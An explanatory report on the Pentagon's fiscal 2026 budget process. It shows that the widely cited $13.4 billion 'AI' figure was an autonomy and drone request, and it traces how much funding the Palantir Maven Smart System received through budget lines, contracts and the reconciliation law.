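# The Pentagon's 2026 AI budget and the Maven Smart System's share of it

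## Budget requests, appropriations, contracts and the Maven system

The Maven Smart System (MSS), a software platform from the American company Palantir, puts military data from many sources on one map and helps commanders choose and strike targets. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) decided to make MSS a permanent program with its own place in the budget. Some coverage of the decision also put the Pentagon's AI spending for the year at $13.4 billion. How much of that goes to Maven?

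A percentage calculated from the sums reported for Maven and the $13.4 billion means very little, because the figures measure different things. The $13.4 billion was a request to Congress for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Some of the Maven sums are yearly budgets, and others are the most that the Pentagon could order from Palantir over the life of a contract.

### From a request to a payment

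Each year the President sends Congress a budget for the coming fiscal year, which starts on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026. The budget is only a request, and Congress can raise or lower any amount in it, drop programs, or add programs the President did not request, as the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026) explains.

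Congress responds to the request with two laws. The National Defense Authorization Act approves programs and names amounts for them, but it provides no money. For fiscal 2026 it authorized $890.6 billion for national defense, $8.0 billion more than the request, according to *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan staff that briefs members of Congress. To spend money, the Pentagon needs an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit money for stated purposes. Congress can appropriate money even for a program it has not authorized.

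The defense appropriations act for fiscal 2026 became law on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year. It provided $839.2 billion, which is $8.4 billion more than the request for the same activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026). The authorized total is larger, mainly because the authorization act also covers military construction and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work.

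The Pentagon began fiscal 2026 with a 42-day shutdown and then ran until the end of January on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that roughly extends the previous year's funding. The resolution barred it from using fiscal 2026 money to start new research programs or speed up production. In the autumn of 2022, an earlier continuing resolution had held up money for moving parts of Maven to the Pentagon's new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reports that the office's deputy head, Margaret Palmieri, called that resolution the one thing preventing the whole transition.

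Once an appropriation is law, the White House budget office releases the money in portions, and the Pentagon can begin to obligate it. An obligation is a binding commitment to pay, such as a signed order under a contract. The Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to obligate more than Congress has appropriated unless another law specifically allows it. After the contractor delivers, the Treasury sends the payment, which budget documents call an outlay. In the White House chapter's terms, outlays are the measure of government spending.

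Years can pass between the first of these steps and the last. The Pentagon entered fiscal 2026 with $382.4 billion that earlier Congresses had appropriated and that it could still commit but had not. Money appropriated for 2026 may therefore fund orders placed in 2027 and payments made in 2028, and some of the Pentagon's 2026 payments came from much older appropriations laws.

### Annual money, mandatory money and three accounts

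Most defense spending is discretionary, which means Congress sets the amount each year in an appropriations act. Mandatory spending, such as Social Security, is provided by other laws and does not depend on that annual decision. The distinction hardly matters for the Pentagon in an ordinary year. The only mandatory item in the fiscal 2026 defense appropriations act is half a billion dollars for the CIA's retirement fund.

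Fiscal 2026 was unusual because Congress provided a large amount of mandatory defense money in addition to the annual appropriations act. A reconciliation law passed in July 2025, P.L. 119-21, provided $156.2 billion for defense, including $152.3 billion for the Pentagon. The Pentagon had already built part of this money into its plans. The Department of Defense's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists $113.3 billion in mandatory funds and a discretionary request of $848.3 billion. The discretionary request alone is more than a tenth below the combined $961.6 billion.

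The budget books also mislead by calling the $113.3 billion a 2026 mandatory request. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress enacted the reconciliation law during fiscal 2025, so this is 2025 money, which the Pentagon may obligate through fiscal 2029. The "request" is a plan for how much of it to release in 2026. The law did not match that plan item by item. According to the explanatory statement to the 2026 appropriations act, which the Senate Appropriations Committee published, the Pentagon found about $26.6 billion in shortfalls where the request and the reconciliation law did not fit together. The totals of the February 2026 act do not include mandatory items, so it matters whether a sum in the fiscal 2026 request was mandatory or discretionary.

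Most AI spending in the defense budget is in three large accounts that also pay for much else, and there is no separate account for AI. The table shows the three accounts' discretionary funding through fiscal 2026, in billions of dollars.

| Account | Requested | Authorized | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, development, test and evaluation | 142.0 | 145.7 | 145.9 |
| Procurement | 153.1 | 161.7 | 167.5 |
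| Operation and maintenance | 295.7 | 291.5 | 294.4 |

Congress appropriated $14.4 billion more for procurement alone than the administration had requested. That difference is larger than the entire $13.4 billion reported in headlines, which is a good reason not to treat a request as a budget.

The research account pays for work on systems still in development and for improvements to some already in use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on research funding, the Pentagon sorts this work into eight categories, from basic research to software and digital technology pilot programs, the last of which it added in its fiscal 2021 request. Each activity has a code called a program element. In the code 0602709A, for instance, "06" stands for research and development, "02" for applied research and "A" for the Army, and the whole string identifies the Army's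 work on night vision. People call these numbered entries budget lines, and finding the right one is the first step in working out what a program costs.

Procurement money pays for lasting equipment such as aircraft, radios and missiles. The Pentagon usually has three years to obligate it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on procurement. Operation and maintenance money pays for running the forces, including fuel and many services, and Congress typically makes it available for only one year.

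Software doesn't fit this scheme well. A license can look like equipment, a subscription is more like a service, and adding new features is close to development. The cost of a single product can be split across several lines in different accounts, so a reader who finds one of them may not have found the whole cost.

### Programs of record and contract ceilings

A program of record has its own budget line and a place in the Future Years Defense Program, the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. The March 2026 memo ordered this status for MSS, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. (CJADC2 is the plan to link the sensors, weapons and commanders of all US forces.) Virginia Burger, a defense analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that the status was as permanent as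 a program can get within the Pentagon.

A program of record is permanent in the sense that it has a settled place in the Pentagon's plans. The five-year plan accompanying the fiscal 2026 request covers 2026 to 2030, but everything after the first year is a projection that the administration has not yet formally requested. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the subject notes that the plan's detailed data are classified. Congress must still appropriate money for a program of record, but such a program is much more likely to be in each year's request than a project that depends on whatever money its sponsors can spare.

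For large software contracts, the Pentagon often agrees on terms with a company and then places orders as it chooses, up to a limit called the contract ceiling. The ceiling caps total orders over the contract's whole life. It tends to appear in headlines because it is the largest figure and is public from the first day.

Suppose the Pentagon signs a five-year software contract with a ceiling of $500 million. In the first year, Congress appropriates $60 million for the budget line that funds the software, and the program office places orders worth $45 million. By the end of September, the company has delivered part of the work and received $30 million.

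A news report could accurately use any of these four numbers. The company has received $30 million and is entitled to another $15 million once it delivers the rest of the orders. The program office was allowed to commit $60 million. It may spend the $15 million it did not use for these orders on other things on the same budget line, such as cloud computing, or keep it for the next year if the account permits. The contract's ceiling is $500 million. Dividing that by five gives $100 million a year, which does not match any actual yearly amount. At the first year's pace, the orders would total $225 million by the end of the contract, less than half the ceiling.

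The ceiling gives the program office no money either. The contract would permit an $80 million order in that first year, but with only $60 million in the budget line, the Antideficiency Act would prohibit it unless the office found lawful funds elsewhere. If the contract is open to other parts of the military, they can place orders with money from their own budgets, so the company can earn more from the software in a year than the program's budget line contains. Neither a budget line nor a ceiling therefore measures a contractor's revenue.

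### Project Maven, NGA Maven and the Maven Smart System

The name "Maven" can refer to more than one thing. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to use AI to analyze video and images from drones and other surveillance aircraft, which were collecting far more than analysts could watch. The software was meant to detect, tag and track objects. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees objected to the military use of their work, according to Military.com's *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract*. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work.

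Around 2022 the Pentagon began to divide the project. The image-analysis part, now called NGA Maven, went to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial imagery, and became a program of record there in 2023. Much of the rest went to the CDAO, the office that now runs MSS. The Pentagon had renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office by late November 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The fiscal 2026 budget uses the older name.

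A statement that "Maven became a program of record" may therefore refer to NGA Maven in 2023 or to MSS in 2026. The two were never fully separate in practice. The NGA continued to handle system administration and support for MSS until the 2026 memo ordered those tasks transferred to the CDAO, and in a 2024 press release Palantir described the NGA's program as the source of the cloud infrastructure, software and AI behind the CDAO's work. The separation matters more for the budget, because Congress sets out the NGA's funding in a classified annex. Public documents therefore contain a fair amount about the cost of MSS but very little about that of NGA Maven.

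MSS helps users select targets and plan strikes, as well as finding objects in drone footage. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* describes a public demonstration in March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO and once led Project Maven. The user sees several data feeds on one map and can switch types of data on and off. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. When something on the map looks like a target, a few mouse clicks register it as a detection and pass it into a workflow. The software then proposes courses of action, including which aircraft or other weapon would best suit the target. The user picks one, and the same system carries the decision through to the strike.

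A former senior defense official called the demonstration an "extended Palantir commercial" and complained that it left viewers believing that AI was running the war with Iran, which the official said it was not. The demonstration is still useful as a description of the product's functions, and it helps explain why demand grew so fast. A Pentagon official said MSS had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the Iran campaign had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Stanley describes MSS as software-as-a-service, which means the Pentagon pays for continuing access instead of buying a copy outright, so it has to find money for MSS every year it wants to keep using it.

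## Where the $13.4 billion figure comes from

In June 2025, senior officials briefed reporters on the fiscal 2026 request. Brandi Vincent of DefenseScoop asked for the total AI request and how it compared with 2025. According to the transcript, the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, a senior defense official replied that this was the first budget to give autonomy its own section, and that the request was $13.4 billion "for autonomy and autonomous systems". The official then broke down that figure, most of which was for uncrewed aircraft, but gave no total for AI and no comparison with 2025.

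A Navy official who spoke next discussed AI and autonomy separately. The official said AI would appear throughout the Navy's weapon systems, and gave a figure for autonomy of $5.3 billion across the Navy and Marine Corps, $2.2 billion more than in fiscal 2025. Later in the briefing, another reporter asked how much the Pentagon was investing in offensive drones. The senior defense official pointed back to the $13.4 billion, saying it was "all largely geared towards those platforms". In under an hour, the senior official had used the same figure to answer a question about AI and one about drones, though it fits the drone question much better.

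The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025), published in July, supports that reading. It lists the $13.4 billion as money for "autonomous and remotely operated systems", a wide category that includes aircraft that a pilot on the ground steers by radio for the whole flight.

A later chapter has a separate paragraph on AI, which it describes as "an overlaying capability that will pervade every system", but it gives no amount for AI and so no official total for 2026. The chapter does give amounts for several other technologies: $2.9 billion for microelectronics, $223.7 million for an office that works on laser and microwave weapons, and $59.5 million for a quantum program. It gives none for hypersonic weapons or space technology.

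### From an autonomy request to AI spending

MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported on the briefing the same day. Its article described the $13.4 billion as a separate budget line for "autonomy and AI systems". The official had said only "our autonomy line". MeriTalk added "and AI", which was understandable given the question the official was answering. The article still made clear that the money was part of a request that faced a difficult path through Congress.

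Nine months later the figure appeared in coverage of the Maven decision. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* says under its headline that the Pentagon "is spending $13.4 billion on AI this year alone". That line leaves out autonomy altogether and describes a request as spending. The body of the article, which many readers don't reach, is more careful, referring to a "dedicated AI and autonomy budget line" and crediting MeriTalk's account of the request.

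The timing made the second change worse. When the request came out in June 2025, nobody could have known what Congress would provide. By late March 2026, the defense appropriations act had been law for more than six weeks, and it was a better guide to the money available for the year.

The description of a smaller part of the total changed in the same way. The official said that $1.2 billion would pay for "enabling capabilities", such as "the autonomy software" that lets the vehicles operate together. MeriTalk called this "supporting software and cross-domain integration", and Tom's Hardware called it "supporting AI software". No one made up a number, but each writer paraphrased the one before, and each paraphrase brought the description closer to AI.

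The word "line" is also misleading, because the $13.4 billion is spread over 348 budget lines, according to *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025), an article in the trade publication Inside Defense. The official seems to have meant a heading in the Pentagon's presentation. The count comes from using a budget search tool to look for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated" in the documents that justify each request. The terms appeared in 62 procurement documents and 286 others.

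That is good evidence of how widely the money is spread, but weaker evidence of exactly what the Pentagon counted. A document can mention autonomy in passing while nearly all of the money goes to something else, and the search would miss a drone program whose documents say only "unmanned." No single official manages the $13.4 billion, and Congress does not vote on it as one amount. Finding out how much of it Congress approved requires tracing each program through the appropriations act.

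### The $200 million for automation and AI

Some accounts include a further $200 million for AI and automation in the autonomy total. MeriTalk's article probably contributes to this, because it lists the $200 million under its autonomy heading, directly after the parts of the $13.4 billion, and describes it as "specifically for AI and automation technology".

The Department of Defense transcript shows that the $200 million was part of $1.8 billion for audit-related activities. The senior defense official mentioned it in the opening statement, before Vincent's question. Together with $150 million to replace business systems, it was meant to speed up the checking of the Pentagon's financial statements. The Pentagon wants a clean audit opinion by the end of 2028. MeriTalk reported this purpose in the sentence after the sum, but a reader who stops at the heading will think the money is for drone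 software rather than accounting software.

The parts of the autonomy total that MeriTalk lists add up to about $13.24 billion. Rounding is enough to explain the gap between that sum and $13.4 billion, because the three largest parts are each rounded to the nearest $100 million, which could understate the sum by almost $150 million. Adding $200 million to the parts gives $13.44 billion, but that close match doesn't necessarily mean the total includes the $200 million.

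### Earlier budgets did give an AI total

Vincent's question was reasonable, because the Pentagon had published a total for AI in most recent years. Two Department of Defense press releases from the first Trump administration, *DOD Releases Fiscal Year 2020 Budget Proposal* (2019) and *DOD Releases Fiscal Year 2021 Budget Proposal* (2020), each include one. Fox News reported the fiscal 2022 figure and noted that the 2023 request had none. The Pentagon's chief financial officer said at the time that the exact amount was still being worked out, according to Potomac Officers Club's *White House Proposes $130B for Defense R&D in Advanced Tech*. The 2024 request included a total again, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon requesting more than $3B for AI, JADC2* reported, and the Pentagon asked for the same amount the next year.

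| Fiscal year | Requested for AI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $927 million |
| 2021 | $841 million |
| 2022 | $874 million |
| 2023 | No figure |
| 2024 | $1.8 billion |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion |
| 2026 | No figure in the overview |

The $13.4 billion is best compared with the autonomy totals, which the 2020 and 2021 releases listed separately from AI. Defense One (2019) noted this separation when the 2020 request came out. Putting $13.4 billion in the last row would imply that the Pentagon's AI request grew more than sevenfold in a year, which nothing in the budget documents supports.

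The 2020 release lists $3.7 billion for "Unmanned / Autonomous projects", and the 2021 release lists $1.7 billion for "Autonomy". The narrower label probably accounts for some of the drop, so even the autonomy totals are hard to compare across years. The Pentagon had also published these totals before the official's 2025 remark about a first look, though perhaps not in a section of their own.

The older AI totals would have been better suited to a comparison with Maven. The 2020 total covered the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a predecessor of the CDAO, and "Advanced Image Recognition", which is close to what Project Maven was doing. But even the older totals were not clearly defined. When the 2025 request came out, officials could not immediately list the programs behind the $1.8 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Why the Pentagon didn’t request higher funding for AI in fiscal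 2025* (2024). That year's budget overview described the money as support for workforce development and department-wide data management as well as AI capabilities.

### Why the Pentagon struggles to count its AI spending

In December 2020 Congress directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to list all of the Pentagon's AI activities, with the budget line and funding for each. The inventory the center delivered in April 2021 had 685 entries but gave no total for the funding.

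The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the inventory in two reports in early 2022. *Artificial Intelligence*, the February report on weapon systems, lists 685 projects, with 232 in the Army, 215 in the Navy, 80 in the Air Force and Space Force, 33 in the Marine Corps, and 125 in other parts of the Pentagon. Research accounts paid for 602 of them and procurement accounts for 83.

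The inventory left out classified projects and everything funded by operation and maintenance money, because the center searched the budget documents by computer and the documents for those two groups were not machine-readable. Officials could not estimate how many projects they had missed. These are large omissions for a program like Maven, since the image-analysis part now has a classified budget and the Pentagon often pays for software services with operation and maintenance money.

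Costs were harder to determine than coverage. For example, a $100 million budget line for a new armored vehicle might include software to recognize targets. The budget document would give the total and might mention the software, but it would not show the software's share. Counting the whole vehicle as AI would make the figure far too high, while leaving it out would miss real AI work. GAO found that budget documents generally lack this detail, so the Pentagon could not identify its overall AI funding.

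The second report, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* of March 2022, examines the causes. The center said that AI is a capability embedded in other systems and has no budget line of its own, which is almost what the Pentagon wrote in its 2026 overview. GAO surveyed 39 Pentagon organizations and found no consistent definition of AI or method for tracking it. The reporting rules added to the problem by exempting software inside weapon systems from the Pentagon's information technology budget, because officials cannot readily identify it. Only 135 of the 685 activities had appeared in that budget.

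Outside analysts also have to choose what to include. GovWin's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* arrives at $20.9 billion for fiscal 2025, more than eleven times the official AI request of $1.8 billion. GovWin, which sells market research to contractors, got a higher total because it counted the full cost of every program that used AI at all. It acknowledges that this includes spending on other technologies.

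GAO has since closed two of its recommendations as implemented. The Pentagon issued a common vocabulary for AI in September 2023 and later produced a roadmap for its AI inventory and budget data. But officials still could not itemize the $1.8 billion in March 2024, and the 2026 overview has no AI total. The fiscal 2027 request does have one, $58.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

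Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) traced the count of 685 AI projects to the April 2021 report to Congress, and C4ISRNET (2023) also gave the right year and credited GAO. In March 2026, when the count was almost five years old, a Tom's Hardware article said the Pentagon "now oversees" more than 685 AI projects "tied to weapons systems" and credited the Congressional Research Service. The count had never been limited to weapons; C4ISRNET had written that "several" of the projects had ties to major weapon systems. The current number is surely different, and probably a good deal higher, but it cannot be determined from the 2021 inventory.

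### Does money for autonomy count as money for AI?

The broad label is defensible. A drone that loses contact with its operator and continues its mission has to work out where it is, recognize what is in front of it and choose what to do next, all of which are standard AI problems. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy defines AI to include "the smart software behind autonomous physical systems". Some of the $13.4 billion was clearly for such software. At the briefing, an Air Force official said that part of an $807 million request for drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters would go to developing their autonomy.

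The total also includes much that isn't AI, such as airframes, engines and hulls. A remotely operated aircraft may need very little AI because a person is flying it. Some machines that act by themselves also need little. An autopilot that holds a heading, for example, follows fixed rules. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, calls such systems "automated" and reserves "autonomous" for systems that can choose among different courses of action.

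*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) measured the overlap between autonomy and AI in the fiscal 2020 research budgets of the military services and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The paper split the budgets into 2,312 components, the smallest units in the documents, and searched their descriptions with one list of words for autonomy and another for AI. The autonomy list matched 789 components and the AI list 287. More than two-thirds of the money for AI-related research was also related to autonomy, while less than a third of the money for autonomy-related research was related to AI.

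So most AI research was also autonomy research, but most autonomy research had no visible connection with AI. This is a reason not to use an autonomy total as an AI total, although the numbers are rough. The autonomy list includes very general words such as "algorithm" and "automatic", which will have matched projects that have little to do with drones and lowered the share of autonomy research that involved AI. The AI list includes "autonomous vehicle", which raises that share. Konaev and colleagues acknowledge that program managers may also have added fashionable terms to their descriptions.

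Taking a third of the $13.4 billion would not give a reliable figure for AI spending. The study covers only early-stage research from six budgets earlier, while the 2026 total also includes purchases of finished vehicles. My guess is that AI accounts for a smaller share of a purchase than of a research project, but nobody has published the figures needed to check.

Even the broad label does little to help compare the $13.4 billion with Maven. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon generally uses "AI" to mean software that analyzes large amounts of data, finds patterns, makes predictions or automates routine tasks, often to support a person's decision. That definition fits Maven much better than it fits a drone. Yet the official's breakdown of the $13.4 billion listed only vehicles and the software that makes them work together, and did not mention a system like Maven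 that helps commanders choose targets on a map.

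## What the $13.4 billion was to buy, and what Congress funded

At the June 2025 briefing, the senior defense official divided the $13.4 billion into five parts. Aircraft took 70% of it.

| Part | Requested | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft | $9.4 billion | 70% |
| Surface vessels | $1.7 billion | 13% |
| Software and other enabling technology | $1.2 billion | 9% |
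| Underwater systems | $734 million | 5% |
| Ground vehicles | $210 million | 2% |
| Not explained by the parts | about $156 million | 1% |

Vehicles of all kinds make up $12.04 billion, or about 90%, of the request. Software and other technology that the vehicles share make up about 9%.

The Department of Defense transcript incorrectly gives the underwater figure as "$7.34 million". With that amount, the parts would add up to almost $900 million less than the total. Using MeriTalk's figure of $734 million leaves a gap small enough to be due to rounding.

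Defenses against drones seem to be separate, since the official gave a different figure for them, $3.1 billion.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of the programs in each part. Its budget books give requests for individual programs, and a program's purpose usually shows which part it would belong to. These matches are inferences, since the books don't mark any program as belonging to the $13.4 billion.

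### Aircraft

The largest part is the hardest to account for. The Department of Defense's *Program Acquisition Cost by Weapon System* (2025), which covers research and purchases for major weapons, has five entries for uncrewed aircraft. The largest request is $1,141.9 million for the Navy's MQ-25 Stingray, a carrier-based drone that refuels other planes. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters, are next at $804.4 million. The Triton and Global Hawk surveillance aircraft share an entry of $690.8 million, and two older drones, the Reaper and the Gray Eagle, have requests of $339.7 million and $15.8 million.

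Together these come to about $3.0 billion, less than a third of the $9.4 billion. The rest must be in programs too small for the book, in classified programs, or in accounts the book doesn't cover, such as operation and maintenance. The book has no entry for small Army drones, for example. At the briefing, an Army official gave a figure of over $1.1 billion for capabilities including short-range and long-range reconnaissance and "launched effects", which are small drones released from a larger aircraft or vehicle. The official had been asked about both drones and defenses against them, so it isn't clear that all of this was for drones.

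The Navy and Marine Corps total of $5.3 billion spans several of the senior official's categories, including the MQ-25, vessels and underwater vehicles. If the Navy counted its programs the same way the official did, the $5.3 billion was about 40% of the $13.4 billion, and the MQ-25 alone made up more than a fifth of the $5.3 billion.

Most of the MQ-25 money was for hardware. The Navy asked for $646.9 million, 57% of the program's request, to buy three aircraft and order parts early for three more. Another $189.6 million was for the control stations, communications and networks that crews on carriers and ashore use to operate the aircraft. The remaining $305.5 million was for development, including flight tests and work on the control stations. Boeing builds the airframe and Lockheed Martin builds the control system. The aircraft needs a lot of software to fly from a carrier and refuel other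 planes, but the book's entry doesn't mention AI, and nothing in it suggests that AI is a large part of the cost.

The CCA request is closer to what most people mean by military AI. It included $789.4 million for research and development and $15.0 million for purchases. The planned work included "mission autonomy", the software that lets the aircraft do its part of a mission without a pilot, and methods for teaming it with crewed fighters. It also included the design, construction and testing of complete aircraft, for which General Atomics and Anduril are the main contractors. The book gives a single amount for all of this work, so the public figures don't show how much was for autonomy.

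### Vessels, underwater vehicles and ground vehicles

The Pentagon's figures for surface vessels are inconsistent. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025) lists $1,191 million to produce medium uncrewed surface vessels and $809 million to produce small ones. That is $2.0 billion from mandatory funds alone, $300 million more than the official gave for all surface vessels. The weapons book, published in the same month, lists only $129.6 million for medium and large uncrewed vessels, even though its amounts are supposed to include mandatory funds.

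These documents don't explain the differences, but one possible reason is that the reconciliation law was still changing. The Pentagon based the mandatory amounts in its budget books on a House committee's draft of the law, and only 88% of the request in the later overview matched that draft. Some of the money for vessels may have been added or moved after the June briefing. The two large items are for production, so hulls and engines probably account for much of the money, though the overview gives no breakdown.

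The underwater part is easier to match. Four research lines in the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025) are plainly for underwater vehicles:

| Navy research line | Requested ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Advanced Undersea Prototyping | 293.4 |
| Large Unmanned Undersea Vehicles | 185.0 |
| Small and Medium Unmanned Undersea Vehicles | 142.0 |
| Unmanned Undersea Vehicle Core Technologies | 47.1 |

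They add up to $667.5 million, about nine-tenths of the $734 million. The match could be partly coincidence, since the Pentagon may have left out some of this work and counted purchases from other accounts. If the match is roughly right, most of the underwater money was for vehicles still in development, while much of the surface money was for production.

Ground vehicles are the smallest part, at $210 million, and the budget books give little detail on which programs are included. The Pentagon may have counted part of the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle, which used to be called the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle, but it can't have counted the whole program, because the XM30 request was $386.4 million. The Army's robotics lines are much smaller. Its Robotics Development line received $36.6 million for 2026, and a separate line for a tactical uncrewed ground vehicle, which had $89.2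 million in 2025, has no 2026 amount.

### The $1.2 billion for software

Neither the briefing nor the budget overview breaks down the $1.2 billion for "enabling capabilities" any further.

Three items in the budget books have names that fit the description. The mandatory overview lists $188 million for "maritime robotic autonomous systems and enabling technologies" and $34 million for a proving ground for such systems. The Navy also requested $55.7 million for a research line called Unmanned Surface Vehicle Enabling Capabilities. Even if the Pentagon counted all three in full, they would make up less than a quarter of the $1.2 billion. The category also appears to cover more than software, because a proving ground is a place to test vehicles.

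The 9% share is therefore a poor measure of how much software the request would buy. Some software is in the vehicles' own budgets. For example, the $807 million that the Air Force official gave for CCA included autonomy development through Project Venom. Software's true share could be well above 9% if many vehicle programs also include software in their budgets, or lower if much of the $1.2 billion goes to test sites, radios and other equipment.

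### What the two laws provided

Congress funded these purchases through the February 2026 appropriations act and P.L. 119-21, the reconciliation law. Autonomy relied more heavily on the reconciliation law than the defense budget as a whole did. The mandatory overview's items for uncrewed systems, such as the surface vessels, underwater vehicles and CCA, total at least $4.2 billion. If the Pentagon counted all of them in the $13.4 billion, almost a third of the autonomy request was mandatory money, compared with 12% of the Pentagon's whole request.

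The reconciliation law provided money for broad purposes such as shipbuilding and air superiority, and the Pentagon had to divide it among budget lines. In February 2026 the Pentagon sent lawmakers a plan for $151.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Spend $151 Billion on Ships, Missiles, Fighter Jets* (2026). That was almost all of the Pentagon's money under the law, and $38.2 billion more than the 2026 request had assumed. Some of the increase was therefore money that the Pentagon might otherwise have kept for later years.

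About $15 billion of the February plan was to mass-produce low-cost weapons such as drones. That is close to the $13.4 billion autonomy request, but the two figures cover different things. The mandatory overview had a "Low-Cost Weapons" section worth $4.9 billion, and less than a fifth of that was clearly for drones or other autonomous systems. The section also included $1.1 billion for cruise missiles, $250 million for a quantum computing program and $79 million for small nuclear reactors. If the February plan used a similar category, its $15 billion was also for much more than drones. The largest mandatory items for uncrewed boats were instead under shipbuilding, and those for CCA and the MQ-25 were under air superiority.

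### Following programs from request to law

The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget books, published in April 2026, show the 2026 funding for individual programs. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists research lines, and its *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026) lists purchases. Both have columns for the amount the appropriations act provided in 2026, the amount in the P.L. 119-21 spending plan, and the total of the two. Program element codes identify the same research line in the 2026 request and the 2027 books.

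The table follows six research lines, in millions of dollars. It leaves out purchases, so the three MQ-25 aircraft are not in it.

| Research line | Requested | Appropriations act | P.L. 119-21 plan | 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force CCA | 789.4 | 150.6 | 676.8 | 827.3 |
| MQ-25 | 305.5 | 314.8 | 0 | 314.8 |
| Advanced Undersea Prototyping | 293.4 | 60.5 | 389.4 | 449.9 |
| Large underwater vehicles | 185.0 | 0 | 360.0 | 360.0 |
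| Marine Corps CCA | 58.0 | 5.0 | 270.0 | 275.0 |
| Surface vehicle enabling capabilities | 55.7 | 24.1 | 315.3 | 339.4 |

Congress gave all six lines more than the Pentagon had requested, raising their total by 52%, from $1,687.0 million to $2,566.4 million. The two large aircraft programs hardly changed. The big increases went to naval programs and the Marine Corps version of CCA, and nearly all of that extra money came from the reconciliation law. The law provided 78% of the six lines' 2026 total.

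The appropriations act alone doesn't show how much some programs received. The Pentagon requested $143.9 million in annual money for Advanced Undersea Prototyping, and the act provided $60.5 million. The spending plan added $389.4 million, which brought the program to 53% above its full request. The line for large underwater vehicles received nothing from the act, but its total almost doubled.

The same thing happened across underwater research. The request for the four Navy lines totaled $667.5 million, and they received $1,114.3 million, about two-thirds more. Only $60.5 million of that came from the appropriations act.

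Some autonomy programs did not grow. Research on the Triton received $376.4 million, the amount the Pentagon had requested. The research lines for medium and large surface vessels also received the requested amounts, $39.4 million and $57.9 million, all of it from the reconciliation law.

In one case Congress paid for a drone that the Army was trying to give up. At the June 2025 briefing, an Army official named the Gray Eagle among the programs the service was "divesting from", and the 2026 request for it totaled $15.8 million. The appropriations act provided $240.0 million for eight new aircraft, the same number and amount as in 2025. Congress was buying more aircraft of an existing type, not making a choice about AI, but the purchase would still raise any enacted total for autonomy by well over $200 million.

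Both laws funded the Army's small drones. The appropriations act provided $426.0 million to buy them, and the spending plan added $300.0 million. The total of $726.0 million is almost four times the previous year's $190.9 million.

These totals combine two kinds of figures. The appropriations act set the amounts in its column, while the other column shows how the Pentagon planned to divide money Congress had already provided. The Pentagon can obligate the reconciliation money in later years, so orders for a program with $360 million in the 2026 plan may not have reached that amount by the end of September 2026.

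### No official enacted total for autonomy

There does not seem to be an official enacted figure to compare with the $13.4 billion. The 2027 research book gives totals by stage of development and by broad categories such as space, intelligence and special operations. It has no total for autonomy in either the enacted or the spending-plan column.

Adding up the 348 budget lines that Inside Defense found would not solve this, because the calculation would also require knowing which lines the Pentagon counted in June 2025 and how much of each. If the Pentagon counted only part of a line and Congress then changed that line's amount, the autonomy share would have to be estimated again.

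The programs followed here suggest that an enacted total would be higher than $13.4 billion, mainly because of the reconciliation law. That is only a guess, since the six research lines in the table made up about an eighth of the original request. Aircraft and vessel purchases made up much more of it, and cuts to a few of them could cancel out all the research gains.

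## How much Maven receives in the 2026 budget

Funding for the Maven Smart System (MSS) is easier to trace than the autonomy total because most of the public part is in one program, Mission Command Applications. The Pentagon planned to spend more than $103 million on this program in fiscal 2025 and more than $240 million in fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*, which is based on the 2027 budget documents. These are the closest public figures to a yearly budget for MSS.

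It is still only an approximation. The program pays companies other than Palantir, and several other budgets pay for parts of MSS. By late March 2026, the Pentagon had also committed more money to Palantir for MSS than the roughly $240 million it had planned for the whole program that year.

### The line in the budget books

Mission Command Applications is a project within the budget line JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities. (JADC2 is an older abbreviation for CJADC2.) The Pentagon's book of research lines lists only the total for the whole line, so DefenseScoop's rounded amounts for the project can't be checked against it.

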